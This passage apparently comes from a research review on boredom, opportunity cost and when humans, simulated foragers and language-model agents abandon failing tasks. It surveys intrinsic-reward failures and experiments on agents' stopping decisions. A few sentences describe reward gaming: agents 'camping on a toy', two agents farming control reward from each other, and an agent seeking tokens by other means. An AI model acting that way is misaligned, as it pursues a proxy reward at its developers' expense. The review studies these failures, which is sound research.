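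In the arithmetic task, students added either 1 or 3 to each of four digits. For 3, 7, 1 and 9, they would type 4820 in the easier version and 6042 in the harder one. Doing nothing meant sitting in front of a screen for ten seconds. Students chose the harder sums more often when the alternative was doing nothing than when it was the easier sums. The odds of choosing the more demanding option were 2.55 times as high in the laboratory as online. This may be because students at home could look out of the window or check a phone while doing nothing, whereas those in the laboratory sat in a bare room. But students knew when they signed up whether they would take part in the laboratory or online, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

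As Embrey and colleagues point out, almost any theory predicts that choices depend on the available options. The model of Kurzban and colleagues makes the more distinctive prediction that people try less hard at their current task when the alternatives are better. Embrey and colleagues found no such effect. Students were equally accurate whatever the alternative was.

The students' ratings don't clearly support the model either. Online, the alternative made no difference to how demanding or boring they found the sums. In the laboratory, they rated both kinds of sum as more demanding when the alternative was doing nothing. The model predicts the opposite, because these students generally preferred sums to doing nothing, and a worse alternative should make a task feel less effortful. They may have been comparing the two options, since any sum is demanding compared with doing nothing. This problem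 can affect self-reports whenever people rate several activities side by side. It matters less in the experiment by Struk and colleagues, where each student saw only one room.

Toro-Serey, Kane and McGuire (2021), in *Choices favoring cognitive effort in a foraging environment decrease*, paid people to work or wait for the same length of time. In the first experiment, 84 participants received a series of offers worth 4, 8 or 20 cents. One group earned the money by doing quick mental tasks, one by squeezing a handgrip firmly, one by squeezing it lightly, and one by waiting. Participants could reject an offer and move on to the next after a delay. When the work or wait took 10 seconds and the delay lasted 6, the best plan was to reject every 4-cent offer.

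People in the mental-task group accepted more offers than they should have, while those who waited or squeezed firmly accepted too few. In the second experiment, each participant faced several kinds of job, and the preference for mental work disappeared with experience. This is evidence against the explanation that people enjoy mental work for its own sake. Toro-Serey and colleagues suggest instead that mental work had made the time seem shorter, and that people corrected this impression once they could compare mental work with waiting.

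### How long a task feels

A feeling that changes how long a task seems also changes how much people think they give up by doing it. Suppose someone could earn 2 points a minute elsewhere, and a ten-minute wait leads to a reward of 25 points. Waiting means giving up 20 points, so it is worthwhile. If the wait feels like 15 minutes, the person will think they are giving up 30 points and may leave.

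Wolff, Özay-Otgonbayar and colleagues (2025), in *Effort and Boredom Shape Our Experience of Time*, propose that both effort and boredom make time drag. In their model, an internal clock emits pulses and the brain counts them. The clock runs faster when a person is more aroused, and the brain counts more pulses when a person attends to time. Someone bored in a waiting room has little to attend to except time. Someone pedalling hard on an exercise bike is highly aroused and may also be counting the seconds until they can stop.

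The paper presents no new data but cites relevant findings. In one waiting-room study, boredom correlated strongly with how slowly time seemed to pass, and less strongly with people's estimates of how long they had waited. People also overestimate how long they have been exercising when the exercise is very hard. The waiting-room correlation doesn't show whether boredom makes time seem slower or the reverse.

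Wolff and colleagues say mental effort makes time feel longer, while Toro-Serey and colleagues suggest it makes time feel shorter. An example from Wolff and colleagues shows how both might be right. A person spends an hour naming the colors in which words appear. The first few minutes drag because the task is hard, and the next few pass quickly because the person is absorbed. By the end, the task has become monotonous and time drags again. So demanding work may make time feel shorter only when a person can keep up with it.

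An agent doesn't need to have these distortions, because its harness can measure time and tokens exactly. But a signal copied from human boredom might include them, for example if a developer trained it on people's reports of when they wanted to stop.

### Boredom and information

Agrawal and colleagues propose that a task can become boring even when its rewards have not dropped, because the person has stopped learning from it. *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* (Geana, Wilson and colleagues, 2016) reports three experiments that tested this idea by varying how much useful information a task provided. People were more bored when there was little to learn, and those who were more bored also explored more.

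*Experienced entropy drives choice behavior in a boring decision-making task* (2022) relates people's choices to entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a sequence is. If each possible item $i$ appears with probability $p_i$, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

An option's entropy is zero if it always shows the same picture and 2 bits if it shows four pictures equally often. If one of the four appears 97% of the time and the others 1% each, the entropy is 0.24 bits. People tended to avoid the more monotonous option, and the entropy of what they had seen helped predict their choices.

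But high entropy doesn't guarantee that there is anything to learn, since random numbers also have high entropy. Danckert and Gopal (2024) discuss the sociologist Orrin Klapp's argument that too much information can be as boring as too little, because it turns into noise. An agent that measured only surprise, and not how much its predictions had improved, would rate a broken tool as interesting if the tool returned a different random error each time.

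Animals can't report boredom, so Meagher and Mason (2012), in *Environmental Enrichment Reduces Signs of Boredom in Caged Mink*, looked for it in behavior. They expected a bored animal to take more interest in almost anything, even something unpleasant. They expected an apathetic animal to take less interest in everything, and one that could no longer feel pleasure to take less interest in rewards.

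Researchers studied 16 mink that had spent about seven months in plain wire cages and 13 that also had access to a second, larger cage with running water, shelves and toys. They presented each mink with up to ten stimuli. Some were unpleasant, such as a puff of air or the glove used to handle the animals. Others were neutral, such as a scented candle, or attractive, such as a moving toothbrush that mink like to chase.

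The mink from plain cages approached all three kinds of stimulus sooner and, overall, spent more time touching them. They also ate more treats, but that difference was not significant after correction for the number of tests. They showed no more fear than the other mink and no sign of apathy. Of the three states, boredom fit the results best, but the sample was small and some of the stimulus categories were doubtful. For example, Meagher and Mason had classed bobcat urine as unpleasant because bobcats eat mink, yet it held the animals' attention for about three of the five minutes. A 2025 review, *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, cites the study as evidence that enrichment reduces signs of boredom.

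The students were less bored in the emptier room, while the mink seemed more bored in plain cages. This may be because the students were there for only 15 minutes and couldn't use the objects around them, whereas the mink lived in their cages for months and could play with any toys they had. Boredom may depend both on how much a situation offers and on what seems to be available elsewhere, and the mink study is evidence mainly about how much a situation offers. Opportunity cost could also explain the mink's behavior more simply. A mink in a plain cage gives up very little by inspecting a glove, so it might approach sooner without feeling anything unpleasant.

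### Whether boredom causes people to switch

Most of these experiments don't show that boredom makes people change what they are doing. The students in the room with the puzzle weren't allowed to switch. Geana and colleagues found that boredom correlated with exploration, and Dora and colleagues found that fatigue correlated with choosing leisure. In both cases, a loss of interest in the task could have separately caused the feeling and the switch.

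The sessions were also short. Otto and Daw's participants worked for 15 or 20 minutes, and Toro-Serey's for 42, so the results are weak evidence about people who return to the same project every day. *Bored participants biased data* argues that boredom can influence the results of behavioral research because many laboratory tasks are dull, so it could distort these experiments too.

Experiments that randomly assign people to a boring activity give stronger evidence about causes. In *Self-inflicted pain out of boredom* (2016), Nederkoorn and colleagues showed people a boring, sad or neutral film and let them give themselves electric shocks. People who watched the boring film gave themselves more shocks. Because the films were assigned at random, the film caused the difference, but the experiment can't separate the feeling of boredom from the monotony that produced it.

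The experiment is also an example of boredom leading people to a poor choice. A first shock might satisfy someone's curiosity, but further shocks bring pain and little new information. *Bored participants biased data* lists other problems that researchers have linked to boredom, including gambling, sadistic aggression and poorer decision-making. Boredom may not cause some of these problems, because people who are easily bored could differ from others in many other ways.

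Boredom can accurately signal that the current activity offers little and still lead someone to switch to a worse one. An agent that used a boredom signal would therefore need a separate estimate of what it would gain by switching. A long run of useless results doesn't justify starting another task if that task is worth less than stopping.

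## Simulated agents that learn to forage or are built to get bored

People's boredom is an unreliable guide to what they should do next, so a designer may hope to build agents without it. An agent could instead learn by trial and error when to leave a task.

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward, which is often zero. Training makes the agent more likely to take actions that tend to lead to more total reward. Most methods also multiply later rewards by a discount factor, slightly below 1, for each step of delay.

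### Foragers trained on reward alone

Wispinski and colleagues trained twelve simulated agents to forage. Each agent moved around a flat world, 32 metres square, that contained two patches. The agent earned a reward for every step it spent in a patch, but that reward shrank by about 1% a step. Entering one patch restored the other to its full value. The researchers gave no reward for leaving and built in nothing like boredom.

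After 120 million steps of training, the agents stayed in a patch for about 122 steps on average, by which time the reward had fallen to about 30% of its starting value. They then travelled for about 58 steps without reward to the other patch. They stayed about 10 steps longer for each extra metre between the patches. Like many animals, they overstayed, leaving an average of 15.8 steps later than the marginal value theorem predicts.

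Discounting explains most of the overstaying. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 58 steps away counts for only 56% of its value, so the agent greatly undervalues a fresh patch. With a factor of 0.999, the same reward counts for 94%. The agents that discounted less overstayed less. When Wispinski and colleagues calculated the best leaving times for agents that discount, the average difference between actual and best times fell to 0.9 steps, which was not significantly different from zero. The agents still stayed too long when the patches were 6 or 8 metres apart and left too early when they were 12 metres apart, but these errors partly cancelled in the average.

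The agents had therefore found a nearly correct solution to the problem the researchers set, which differed slightly from the one the theorem solves. A developer who trains an agent with heavy discounting should expect it to overstay even if training goes perfectly.

Wispinski and colleagues also looked for the build-up of activity that Hayden's group had recorded in monkeys. In one agent, the activity of some units rose during each visit to a patch, and it rose faster before early departures. When the patches were further apart, activity rose higher before the agent left, as if the agent had raised a threshold. Longer travel had also slowed the build-up in the monkeys, but the agent's units showed no significant change in speed. The resemblance is suggestive at best, because the correlation between the speed of the build-up and the leaving time was only −0.12 in the paper's main example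 unit, and the researchers didn't alter any units to test whether that changed when the agent left.

Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025), in *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, argue that being able to predict the future lets agents leave patches at good times. They tested DreamerV2, which learns a world model (a network that predicts what will follow each action) and trains on sequences generated by that model. They compared it with PPO and R2D2, which have no world model. The patches were 3 to 9 squares apart, so the best time to stay in a patch ranged from about 24 steps to about 40.

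DreamerV2 stayed in patches for close to the best length of time on all four maps, though it tended to overstay on at least three. PPO wandered between patches and stayed far too long, most of all on the map where it should have left soonest. R2D2 showed no sign of learning the task.

This is weak evidence that an agent needs a world model, because the researchers didn't tune any of the algorithms and trained each for only 1.5 million steps. Wispinski and colleagues' agents also had no world model, but they came close to the best leaving times on a similar task after 80 times as much training. A world model may mainly speed up learning.

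Agents can therefore learn when to leave a patch by training on reward, but both experiments made this easy. Every step in a patch brought a reward, the patch's colour showed how much was left, and the agents practised on the same kind of patch throughout. An agent looking for a bug in an unfamiliar codebase has none of these advantages.

### Rewarding surprise and rewarding progress

Training on reward works badly when rewards are rare. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, which researchers often use to study this problem, the player scores only after a long series of correct moves. An agent that begins by acting at random may never score at all, and then it has nothing to learn from. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, survey a common remedy, the intrinsic reward. The agent calculates this reward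 from its own experience and adds it to the reward for the task:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + \beta\, r_{\text{intrinsic}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how much the intrinsic part counts.

A simple intrinsic reward is surprise. The agent predicts what it will observe next, and the worse the prediction, the larger the reward. The reward for exploring a new room shrinks as the agent learns to predict what it will see there, so the agent moves on, much as a bored person might.

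The scheme breaks down if the agent finds a television showing static. Nobody can predict static, so the agent's prediction error stays high and it keeps receiving reward. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem. Aubret and colleagues describe an experiment in which random noise in a 3D environment attracted the agent, which passively watched it.

One answer is to reward the agent for improving its predictions instead of for making bad ones. Aubret and colleagues trace this idea, called learning progress, back to work that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1991 on curiosity and boredom in neural networks. The following numbers are invented:

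| Visit | Prediction error in a new room | Prediction error at the television | Progress in the room | Progress at the television |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 | – | – |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

From the second visit on, an agent that seeks surprise gets more reward at the television than in the room. An agent that seeks learning progress gets no reward at the television, and it loses interest in the room only as it runs out of things to learn there.

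In reality, the error on static varies by chance, so an agent can seem to make progress when it has only been lucky. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, deal with this by using two networks. The first predicts the next observation. The second predicts how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The intrinsic reward is

$$r_{\text{intrinsic}} = \hat{\varepsilon}_{\text{old}} - \varepsilon_{\text{new}}$$

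where $\hat{\varepsilon}_{\text{old}}$ is the second network's estimate and $\varepsilon_{\text{new}}$ is the first network's current error, both on a logarithmic scale. On static, the two are equal on average, so lucky and unlucky predictions cancel out.

Hou and colleagues tested the method in several environments, with and without noise. In one version of the game Space Invaders, the agent saw a random picture whenever it chose to do nothing. It scored only 3.9% lower than in the normal game, while the method that had done best in the normal game scored zero.

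The results were less clear in a version of Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. The researchers added an action that froze the car and showed the agent random numbers. The progress-seeking agent explored 67% of the possible combinations of position and speed with this action available, and 76.5% without it. With the noise, it explored more than all six other agents, but the second-best reached 61%, a small gap given how much the progress-seeking agent's five runs varied. Without the noise, four of the six explored more than it did, and the best reached 91%. A reward for progress may therefore make an agent explore less than a simpler reward would in an environment with little randomness.

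Rewarding progress has other limits too. An agent has to watch static for a while before it can tell that it isn't learning from it. Aubret and colleagues also point out that the theory behind the method assumes a long run of further experience, whereas a real agent has to judge its progress from a few observations and an imperfect update. A hard problem can also look just like static at first. An agent that has read half of a difficult codebase may still be no better at predicting what the code does, and a reward for progress would push it to leave shortly before the code started to make sense. Judging a task by its current rate of gain has the same weakness when the reward comes at the end.

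Another remedy is to have the agent predict only the features of the world that its actions affect. Belikov (2026) calls this an easy workaround in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, and it should work for a television that is always on. It can fail if the agent holds the remote control, because its actions then affect the static. In the Mountain Car test of Hou and colleagues, where the agent could switch the noise on, a method of this kind explored 91% of the possibilities without noise and only 13% with it. A coding agent could have the same problem if it can keep rerunning a test that passes or fails at random.

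### A model of boredom

In *Boredom-driven curious learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients*, Yu, Chang and Kanai (2018) explicitly built boredom into an agent with two predictors. The forward model predicts the next situation from the current one and the agent's chosen action. The meta-model predicts it from the current situation alone, so it learns what the agent usually brings about. Yu and colleagues compare the pair to a child throwing a ball for a dog. As the dog learns where the throws tend to go, the child has to invent new ones to keep the game interesting.

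The gap between the two predictions is

$$L = D_{\text{KL}}\left[P(s' \mid s, a)\,\|\,Q(s' \mid s)\right]$$

where $P$ is the forward model's prediction of the next situation $s'$, given the current situation $s$ and action $a$, and $Q$ is the meta-model's. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and it is zero when they are identical. A large gap means that the action led somewhere the agent doesn't usually go.

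After the agent acts, the meta-model trains on the agent's experience and the gap narrows. Yu and colleagues identify this step with boredom, because an outcome that the agent has absorbed is worth less to it in future. The reward is the amount by which the gap has narrowed:

$$R = L_{\text{before}} - L_{\text{after}}$$

Suppose the gap for some action shrinks from 0.8 to 0.5, then to 0.4, and stays there. The agent receives rewards of 0.3, then 0.1, then nothing, so it does better to try an action the meta-model can't yet predict. Yu and colleagues reward the narrowing rather than the gap itself because, they argue, an agent that sought large gaps would get stuck on a few outcomes.

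They tested the agent in a simulated landscape with one region that pulled it in and others that pushed it away. The agent explored for 30,000 steps with no outside reward, and its forward model then trained for another 30,000 steps on the data it had collected. The researchers measured how well this model predicted movement across the whole landscape and compared it with the models of agents that lacked some of the components. They ran each version 128 times.

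| What guided the agent | Average prediction error |
|---|---|
| Boredom, as described above | 1.24% |
| Learning progress of the forward model | 1.29% |
| Rewards drawn at random from the boredom agent's records for the same time step | 1.30% |
| Random rewards | 1.63% |
| No reward, only random movement | 22.1% |

The boredom agent did best, but its lead over the learning-progress agent, though statistically reliable, was only 0.05 percentage points. Even random rewards, unrelated to what the agent had learned, removed most of the error that came from moving at random. Most of the benefit in this landscape therefore came from not getting trapped in one region, and boredom was only one of several ways to avoid that. The landscape contained no randomness, so the experiment doesn't show how the agent would respond to a noisy television.

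The test also measured only how much the agent learned about its world. The agent had no task to finish, so it lost nothing by dropping an activity once it became familiar, whereas an agent with 81 pages to check would lose a lot by doing the same.

### Deciding when to explore

A designer can avoid this problem by leaving the reward alone and giving the agent two modes, one for pursuing the task in the best way it knows and one for exploring. In *When should agents explore?*, Pîslar, Szepesvari and colleagues (2021) compared two kinds of trigger for switching between such modes. A blind trigger switches after a set number of steps, or with a fixed probability at each step, regardless of what is happening. An informed trigger responds to a signal from the agent.

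Their main signal compares what the agent expected with what it got. Leaving out discounting, it is

$$D = \left|V_{\text{then}} - R_{\text{since}} - V_{\text{now}}\right|$$

where $V_{\text{then}}$ is the total reward that the agent expected a certain number of steps ago, $R_{\text{since}}$ is what it has received since, and $V_{\text{now}}$ is what it still expects. If an agent expected 10 points, has received 2 and now expects 3 more, $D$ is 5. It is also 5 if the agent has received 8 and expects 7 more, since the signal responds to good surprises as well as bad ones. That makes sense for exploring, because either kind of surprise means that the agent understands its situation poorly. A rule for abandoning a task should respond only to disappointments.

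The signal can also fail to detect the problem with the agent described earlier, which has believed for an hour that it is ten minutes from finishing. If the task is the data migration, the agent expected 10 points an hour ago, has received nothing since and still expects 10, so $D$ is zero. The signal works if the agent also loses points for the time it spends. At 0.3 points a minute, the ten minutes it expects to need reduce the migration's value to 7 points at both moments, but the agent has lost 18 points in between, so $D$ is 18.

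The size of such a signal varies between tasks, so it is hard to choose a threshold in advance. Pîslar and colleagues adjust the threshold automatically so that the agent switches at a chosen average rate, such as once every 100 steps. A separate program tries several rates and more often uses those that have led to high scores. This is practical in a video game that the agent plays thousands of times. In a single run with a fixed rate, the agent would switch about as often when things were going well as when they were going badly.

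On average across seven Atari games, agents that explored for stretches within a game did better than those that explored one step at a time or for whole games. The evidence for informed triggers is more mixed. In the main comparison, an informed trigger clearly beat its blind equivalent only in Frostbite. In Phoenix, the only version to escape a poor strategy used a blind trigger. Whether starting with exploration was better also depended on the game. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since there were only three runs per game, but they give a designer little reason to expect one trigger to suit every task.

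### Rewards that never run out

Things other than static can also hold an agent's attention forever. Belikov's 2026 review describes a failure it calls "camping on a toy". An agent intrinsically rewarded for control, meaning the ability to bring about many different outcomes predictably, might spend all its time flipping a switch with many settings. An agent rewarded for information about the current state of the world could similarly get stuck rolling a die, because each roll of a fair die provides about 2.6 bits of information, however many times the agent has rolled it.

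Two agents that are rewarded for controlling what happens next can also collect that reward from each other indefinitely without doing anything useful. If one sends a message chosen at random from eight possibilities and the other always answers each message with its own distinct reply, the sender has three bits of control. They can take turns so that both collect the reward. Developers who give intrinsic rewards to teams of software agents would need to watch for such exchanges.

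Belikov describes another, less obvious failure in the common practice of rescaling a novelty reward by comparing each experience with others in the same batch. If the agent's behaviour becomes more repetitive, the rescaling magnifies the small differences that remain, so some experiences still count as novel. If a harness rescaled a boredom signal this way, the signal might never show that an agent was stuck.

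Belikov doubts that a better reward can solve the camping problem and suggests limiting resources instead. Each action would use energy, and the agent's actions would become weaker or less reliable as its energy ran low, so it would have to leave its toy from time to time to find food. The review proposes experiments to test this but reports no results. A token budget is a similar limit, but it would not make a software agent leave its toy unless the agent had to do useful work to earn more tokens. If the agent could get tokens in other ways, the same reward would encourage it to do so, which could be dangerous in a capable agent.

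## Tests of when language-model agents give up on a failing approach

The simulated foragers used only rewards to learn when to leave. A language-model agent should have an advantage, because it can read a useless search result and say that it is useless. But it benefits only if it acts on that judgment and if leaving brings something better than staying. Recent experiments separately measure whether agents recognize a failing approach, abandon it, and do better by switching, and agents that manage one of these often fail at another.

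### A search tool that stops working

The opening example of Claude Haiku 4.5 and the broken search tool comes from an experiment by Zhang and colleagues. They gave agents questions that required combining two facts. Each question came with its own ten paragraphs, two of which contained the facts. An agent had eight actions and could use each one to search the paragraphs, look up a keyword or submit an answer.

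When the tool failed, it returned a paragraph from another question's collection. In some runs it never failed, while in others it failed throughout, recovered after one, two or three failures, or worked at first but failed from the third result on. An agent therefore couldn't do well if it always left at the first useless result or never left.

The researchers measured judgment, belief and action separately. To get a judgment, they copied the conversation, asked the agent in the copy whether the latest result was useful, and discarded the copy so that the question couldn't affect the run. In further copies, they asked three of the smaller models to estimate their chances of being right if they kept searching and if they answered immediately.

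Every model whose judgments the researchers recorded correctly called a failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. The models also usually recognized useful results. When a search first turned up a paragraph with one of the needed facts, four of five models called it useful 77% to 98% of the time, while the small open model Qwen2.5-7B did so 57% of the time.

The models usually kept searching even after judging their results useless. After judging five results in a row useless, Qwen3-8B answered only 1 of 292 questions and the larger Qwen3-32B answered 19 of 284. On the rest, they searched until they ran out of actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1 of 284 questions on its own, but when the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right.

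The smaller models also did better by answering than by continuing when a tool was failing. They were right 15% to 17% of the time if they answered after five useless results, and at most 7% of the time if they continued. Overestimating the value of continuing doesn't explain their persistence well. Qwen3-8B did overestimate it, but Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favored answering.

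The basic instructions may have encouraged some of this searching, because they didn't mention the eight-action limit or say that an unanswered question counted as wrong. So the researchers also tried giving the agents more information.

### Stopping on the evidence or by the clock

Success rates alone can't show why an agent stopped. When a tool fails from the start, useless results pile up as time passes, so an agent that always answers at the sixth action looks just like one that answers after five useless results. Zhang and colleagues told the two apart by comparing different histories at the same step:

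$$\Delta = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{all results useless}) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{latest useless, an earlier one useful})$$

Suppose two runs have each produced five results. In one, all five were useless. In the other, the second was useful and the last three were not. An agent that waits for five useless results in a row answers in the first run and continues in the second, so $\Delta$ is 1 at this step. An agent that always answers at the sixth action does so in both runs, so $\Delta$ is 0. The overall $\Delta$ pools decisions made after three to six results, so a rule of five scores only about a third. A negative value means agents answered more often once they had found something useful, which can be sensible.

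| Model | Success unaided | Success, budget stated | Success, rule enforced | Δ unaided | Δ, budget stated | Δ, rule enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2% | 32.8% | 23.7% | −0.11 | −0.18 | +0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.3% | 31.2% | 32.8% | −0.02 | −0.10 | +0.37 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8% | 46.4% | 47.4% | −0.06 | −0.20 | +0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9% | 58.1% | 57.2% | −0.07 | 0.00 | +0.33 |

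Telling the agents their budget, with a countdown, raised success about as much as enforcing a stopping rule did, and by much more for Qwen2.5-7B. But it made the three smaller models wait for the deadline. When the tool failed throughout, they gave 51% to 79% of their answers on the last action. Doubling the budget moved the median answer from the eighth action to the sixteenth and roughly doubled the number of tool calls, but the agents were not right any more often. This waste matters when the agents could use those actions on other questions.

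Other instructions also failed to make agents base stopping on the evidence. When the prompt told agents to stop after five useless results, only Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B partly complied, with $\Delta$ at +0.09 and +0.08. Showing the smaller models a running count of useless results didn't make them use it to decide when to stop. Permission to answer from memory led Qwen3-8B to answer before seeing any real result on 55% of the questions whose tool would have recovered after three failures. Claude Haiku 4.5, told that each call would deduct a twentieth of the value of a right answer, answered almost every question whatever the evidence, and did at least as well as under the enforced rule. A stated penalty can therefore work well without making an agent sensitive to failure.

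Adding a working backup search tool, which the prompt described as slower and costlier, helped only some models. The two Qwen3 models mostly switched to it after the first useless result. Llama-3.1-8B had switched to the backup on only 17% of questions by its fourth action, and its success rate fell to 5%, compared with 50% when the main tool worked.

Claude Sonnet 5 was a partial exception. It was somewhat more likely to answer after a longer run of failures, but it still used its whole budget on 29 of the 65 questions where the enforced rule took effect. Extra reasoning didn't solve the problem either. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 97% of the questions with a permanently broken tool, up from 11%, but it also gave up quickly on tools that would have recovered after two failures, answering 47% of those questions before it saw a real result.

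### Letting the harness decide

After five judgments of "useless" in a row, the harness enforced the rule by removing every action except submitting an answer. Average success rose by 2.6 to 9.7 points for all four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents answered at the same step whether they had eight actions or sixteen. Claude Sonnet 5's success with a permanently broken tool rose from 40% to 51%, but its average gain of 2.2 points over all six kinds of run could be due to chance.

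Part of the benefit came just from making agents answer. As a control, the researchers replaced the three smaller models' judgments with random signals that said "useless" equally often. The real judgments did only 1 to 3 points better. For Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, random signals still produced more than half of the enforced rule's gain. A crude count of the words a result shared with the question worked about as well as the agent's own judgments.

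The rule also depends on the environment, as a giving-up time does in foraging. The researchers chose a limit of five failures for tools that recover after at most three. When they made the tool recover after five, the harness gave up just too soon, and success in those runs fell by 21 points for Qwen3-8B and 14 points for Qwen3-32B.

Asking for a judgment after every result took three to five extra calls per question. For three of the four open models, the harness could avoid these calls by looking for the judgment in the agent's written reasoning, and success stayed within a point.

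### Predicting that a run will fail

It is harder to recognize that a whole task is becoming impossible than to recognize an irrelevant paragraph. Lin and colleagues tested this ability in five models on four kinds of task: pushing boxes around a grid, answering questions by search, fixing software bugs and running a simulated warehouse. They recorded each run, then replayed it to the same model one turn at a time. At each turn, the model had to give a range for the resources it would still need or declare the task impossible.

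For runs that succeeded, a range scored points only if it contained the true remaining cost $R$, and narrower ranges scored more:

$$S = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\text{upper} - \text{lower}}{R}\right)$$

If 1,000 tokens remained, a range of 800 to 1,200 scored 0.6, and a range of 500 to 900 scored nothing.

In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models guessed too low more often than too high. Weaker models were more optimistic than stronger ones. In failed runs, the models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and this share dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

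Even so, ending each run at the first warning would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, while lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points. GPT-5.2 Instant saved the most, but it raised a false alarm at 6.6% of the turns it judged in successful runs. Claude Opus 4.7 saved the least and raised false alarms at 2.2%. The savings are probably this large despite the late warnings because a single warning ends a run, even if the model would have reversed its judgment a turn later. The savings figures don't subtract the tokens a live agent would need to make the estimates.

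Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on the value of a finished task. Suppose, hypothetically, that 40 of 100 runs fail and each failed run costs 2 dollars. A policy that saves half of that money but loses three successes saves 40 dollars, or about 13 dollars per lost success. A user who values a finished task at 50 dollars should let the runs continue.

Training can improve the warnings. Training a small model on worked examples from the box-pushing task raised its accuracy at judging whether a task was possible from 25.5% to about 90%. Its estimates of the resources needed remained poor, and fewer than half of its ranges contained the true figure even after further training. When trained by reward alone, the model either labelled every task impossible or produced invalid replies.

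Signs of failure may appear in a model's activations before they appear in its statements. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on agents' activations that predicted failure from the first round of interaction. A series of early checks, tuned to keep 90% of the runs that would have succeeded, saved 1.5 to 8.8 times more compute than the best single check. That setting would still lose up to a tenth of the successes. A prediction made this early may mostly reflect how hard the task is, in which case the agent might do better not to start it.

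### Advice from a second model

Developers could instead ask a cheaper model whether an agent should go on. *Good Judgment, Bad Advice* (Vats, 2026) tested this with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on Linux terminal tasks. The harness consulted an adviser after repeated failed commands or repeated output, at every tenth step, and when the agent tried to finish. During the work, the adviser could tell the agent to continue, investigate or recover, or it could abandon the run. At the end, it could accept the work or ask the agent to verify it.

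The main adviser was Jev 1.13, a model built for such choices. Vats compared it with fixed rules, with the small language model Claude Haiku 5.5, and with a placebo. The placebo gave advice at the same kinds of moments but chose it at random, with the same frequencies as Jev in earlier trial runs. If any interruption were enough to help, the placebo would do as well as Jev.

| Adviser | Attempts passed | Average cost per attempt |
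|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | $0.177 |
| Fixed rules | 73.0% | $0.191 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 76.2% | $0.213 |
| Jev | 73.0% | $0.206 |
| Placebo | 71.4% | $0.156 |

In Vats's task-by-task comparison, attempts with Jev cost 19% more than attempts with no adviser and 22% more than attempts with the placebo. The pass rates are less informative because there were only 21 tasks, with three attempts at each. Jev's true effect on the pass rate could be anything from an 11-point loss to a 13-point gain.

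Jev's estimates did help distinguish runs that passed from runs that failed. When Vats replayed 53 of the agent's requests to finish, 23 of the 24 runs that Jev rated at least 50% likely to be complete passed, compared with 23 of the 29 it rated lower. But Jev's estimates were far too low, averaging 50% when 87% of the runs passed, so it mostly asked the agent to recheck correct work. Runs with Jev also took more steps overall, and most of the extra cost came from outside the verification rounds.

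Checks are more useful when an agent is often wrong about being finished. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) started half of its test runs from incomplete work. Requiring evidence before the agent could finish reduced unsupported stops in those runs and added about one turn and 4,650 tokens per run.

No adviser in Vats's experiment abandoned a run. The placebo couldn't, because Jev had never done so in the trial runs, but the other three advisers could have done so in 189 attempts. All 15 attempts at one task failed by hitting a time or cost limit. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of advice can waste money, but not whether abandoning runs at the right time would save any.

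### When stopping pays

These experiments also differ in what an agent gets by leaving. Let $V$ be the value of a success, $p$ the chance of success if the agent continues, $m$ the chance if it stops now, and $C$ the cost it avoids by stopping. Stopping pays when

$$mV + C > pV$$

The smaller models with a broken search tool should have stopped even if further searches were free, because $m$ was 15% to 17% and $p$ was at most 7%. Stopping helps more when a guess is more likely to be right. In a fact-checking version of the test, where a random guess was right half the time, enforcing the rule raised the success rate by 13 to 20 percentage points. In Vats's experiment, abandoning a run counted as failure, so $m$ was zero and quitting could only save money, up to the cap of one dollar per attempt.

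The right fix depends on what goes wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 already recognized useless results, so a better detector would add little, but a rule that made it act on its judgments helped a lot. The models in the replay experiment needed to recognize failure sooner. Jev intervened readily, but following its advice more strictly would only have led to more needless checking. It needed better calibration, so that its estimates matched how often runs succeed.

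### Dropping good ideas too soon

Agents that quit more readily will also abandon some approaches that would have worked. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, can do this many times within one response. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied early open models of this kind on difficult math and science questions. In one example, QwQ-32B-Preview began with an idea that would have worked, dropped it after 411 tokens, and went through 24 more ideas over another 7,270 tokens before guessing.

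On average, wrong answers were 225% longer than right ones and contained 418% more changes of direction. Hard problems could produce both the switching and the mistakes, so this doesn't show that one causes the other. Two other models, given the correct answer, therefore judged whether each abandoned idea could have led to it. More than 70% of wrong answers contained at least one abandoned idea that could have.

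That figure may be too high, because the judges wrongly approved about 18% of bad ideas in a test. If such errors were independent, the judges would have an 87% chance of approving at least one idea in a response with ten bad ones.

Better evidence comes from making it harder for the model to switch. A language model calculates a score $z$ for each possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues lowered the score of words such as "alternatively" near the start of each new idea:

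$$\hat{z} = z - \alpha \quad \text{during the first } \beta \text{ tokens of an idea}$$

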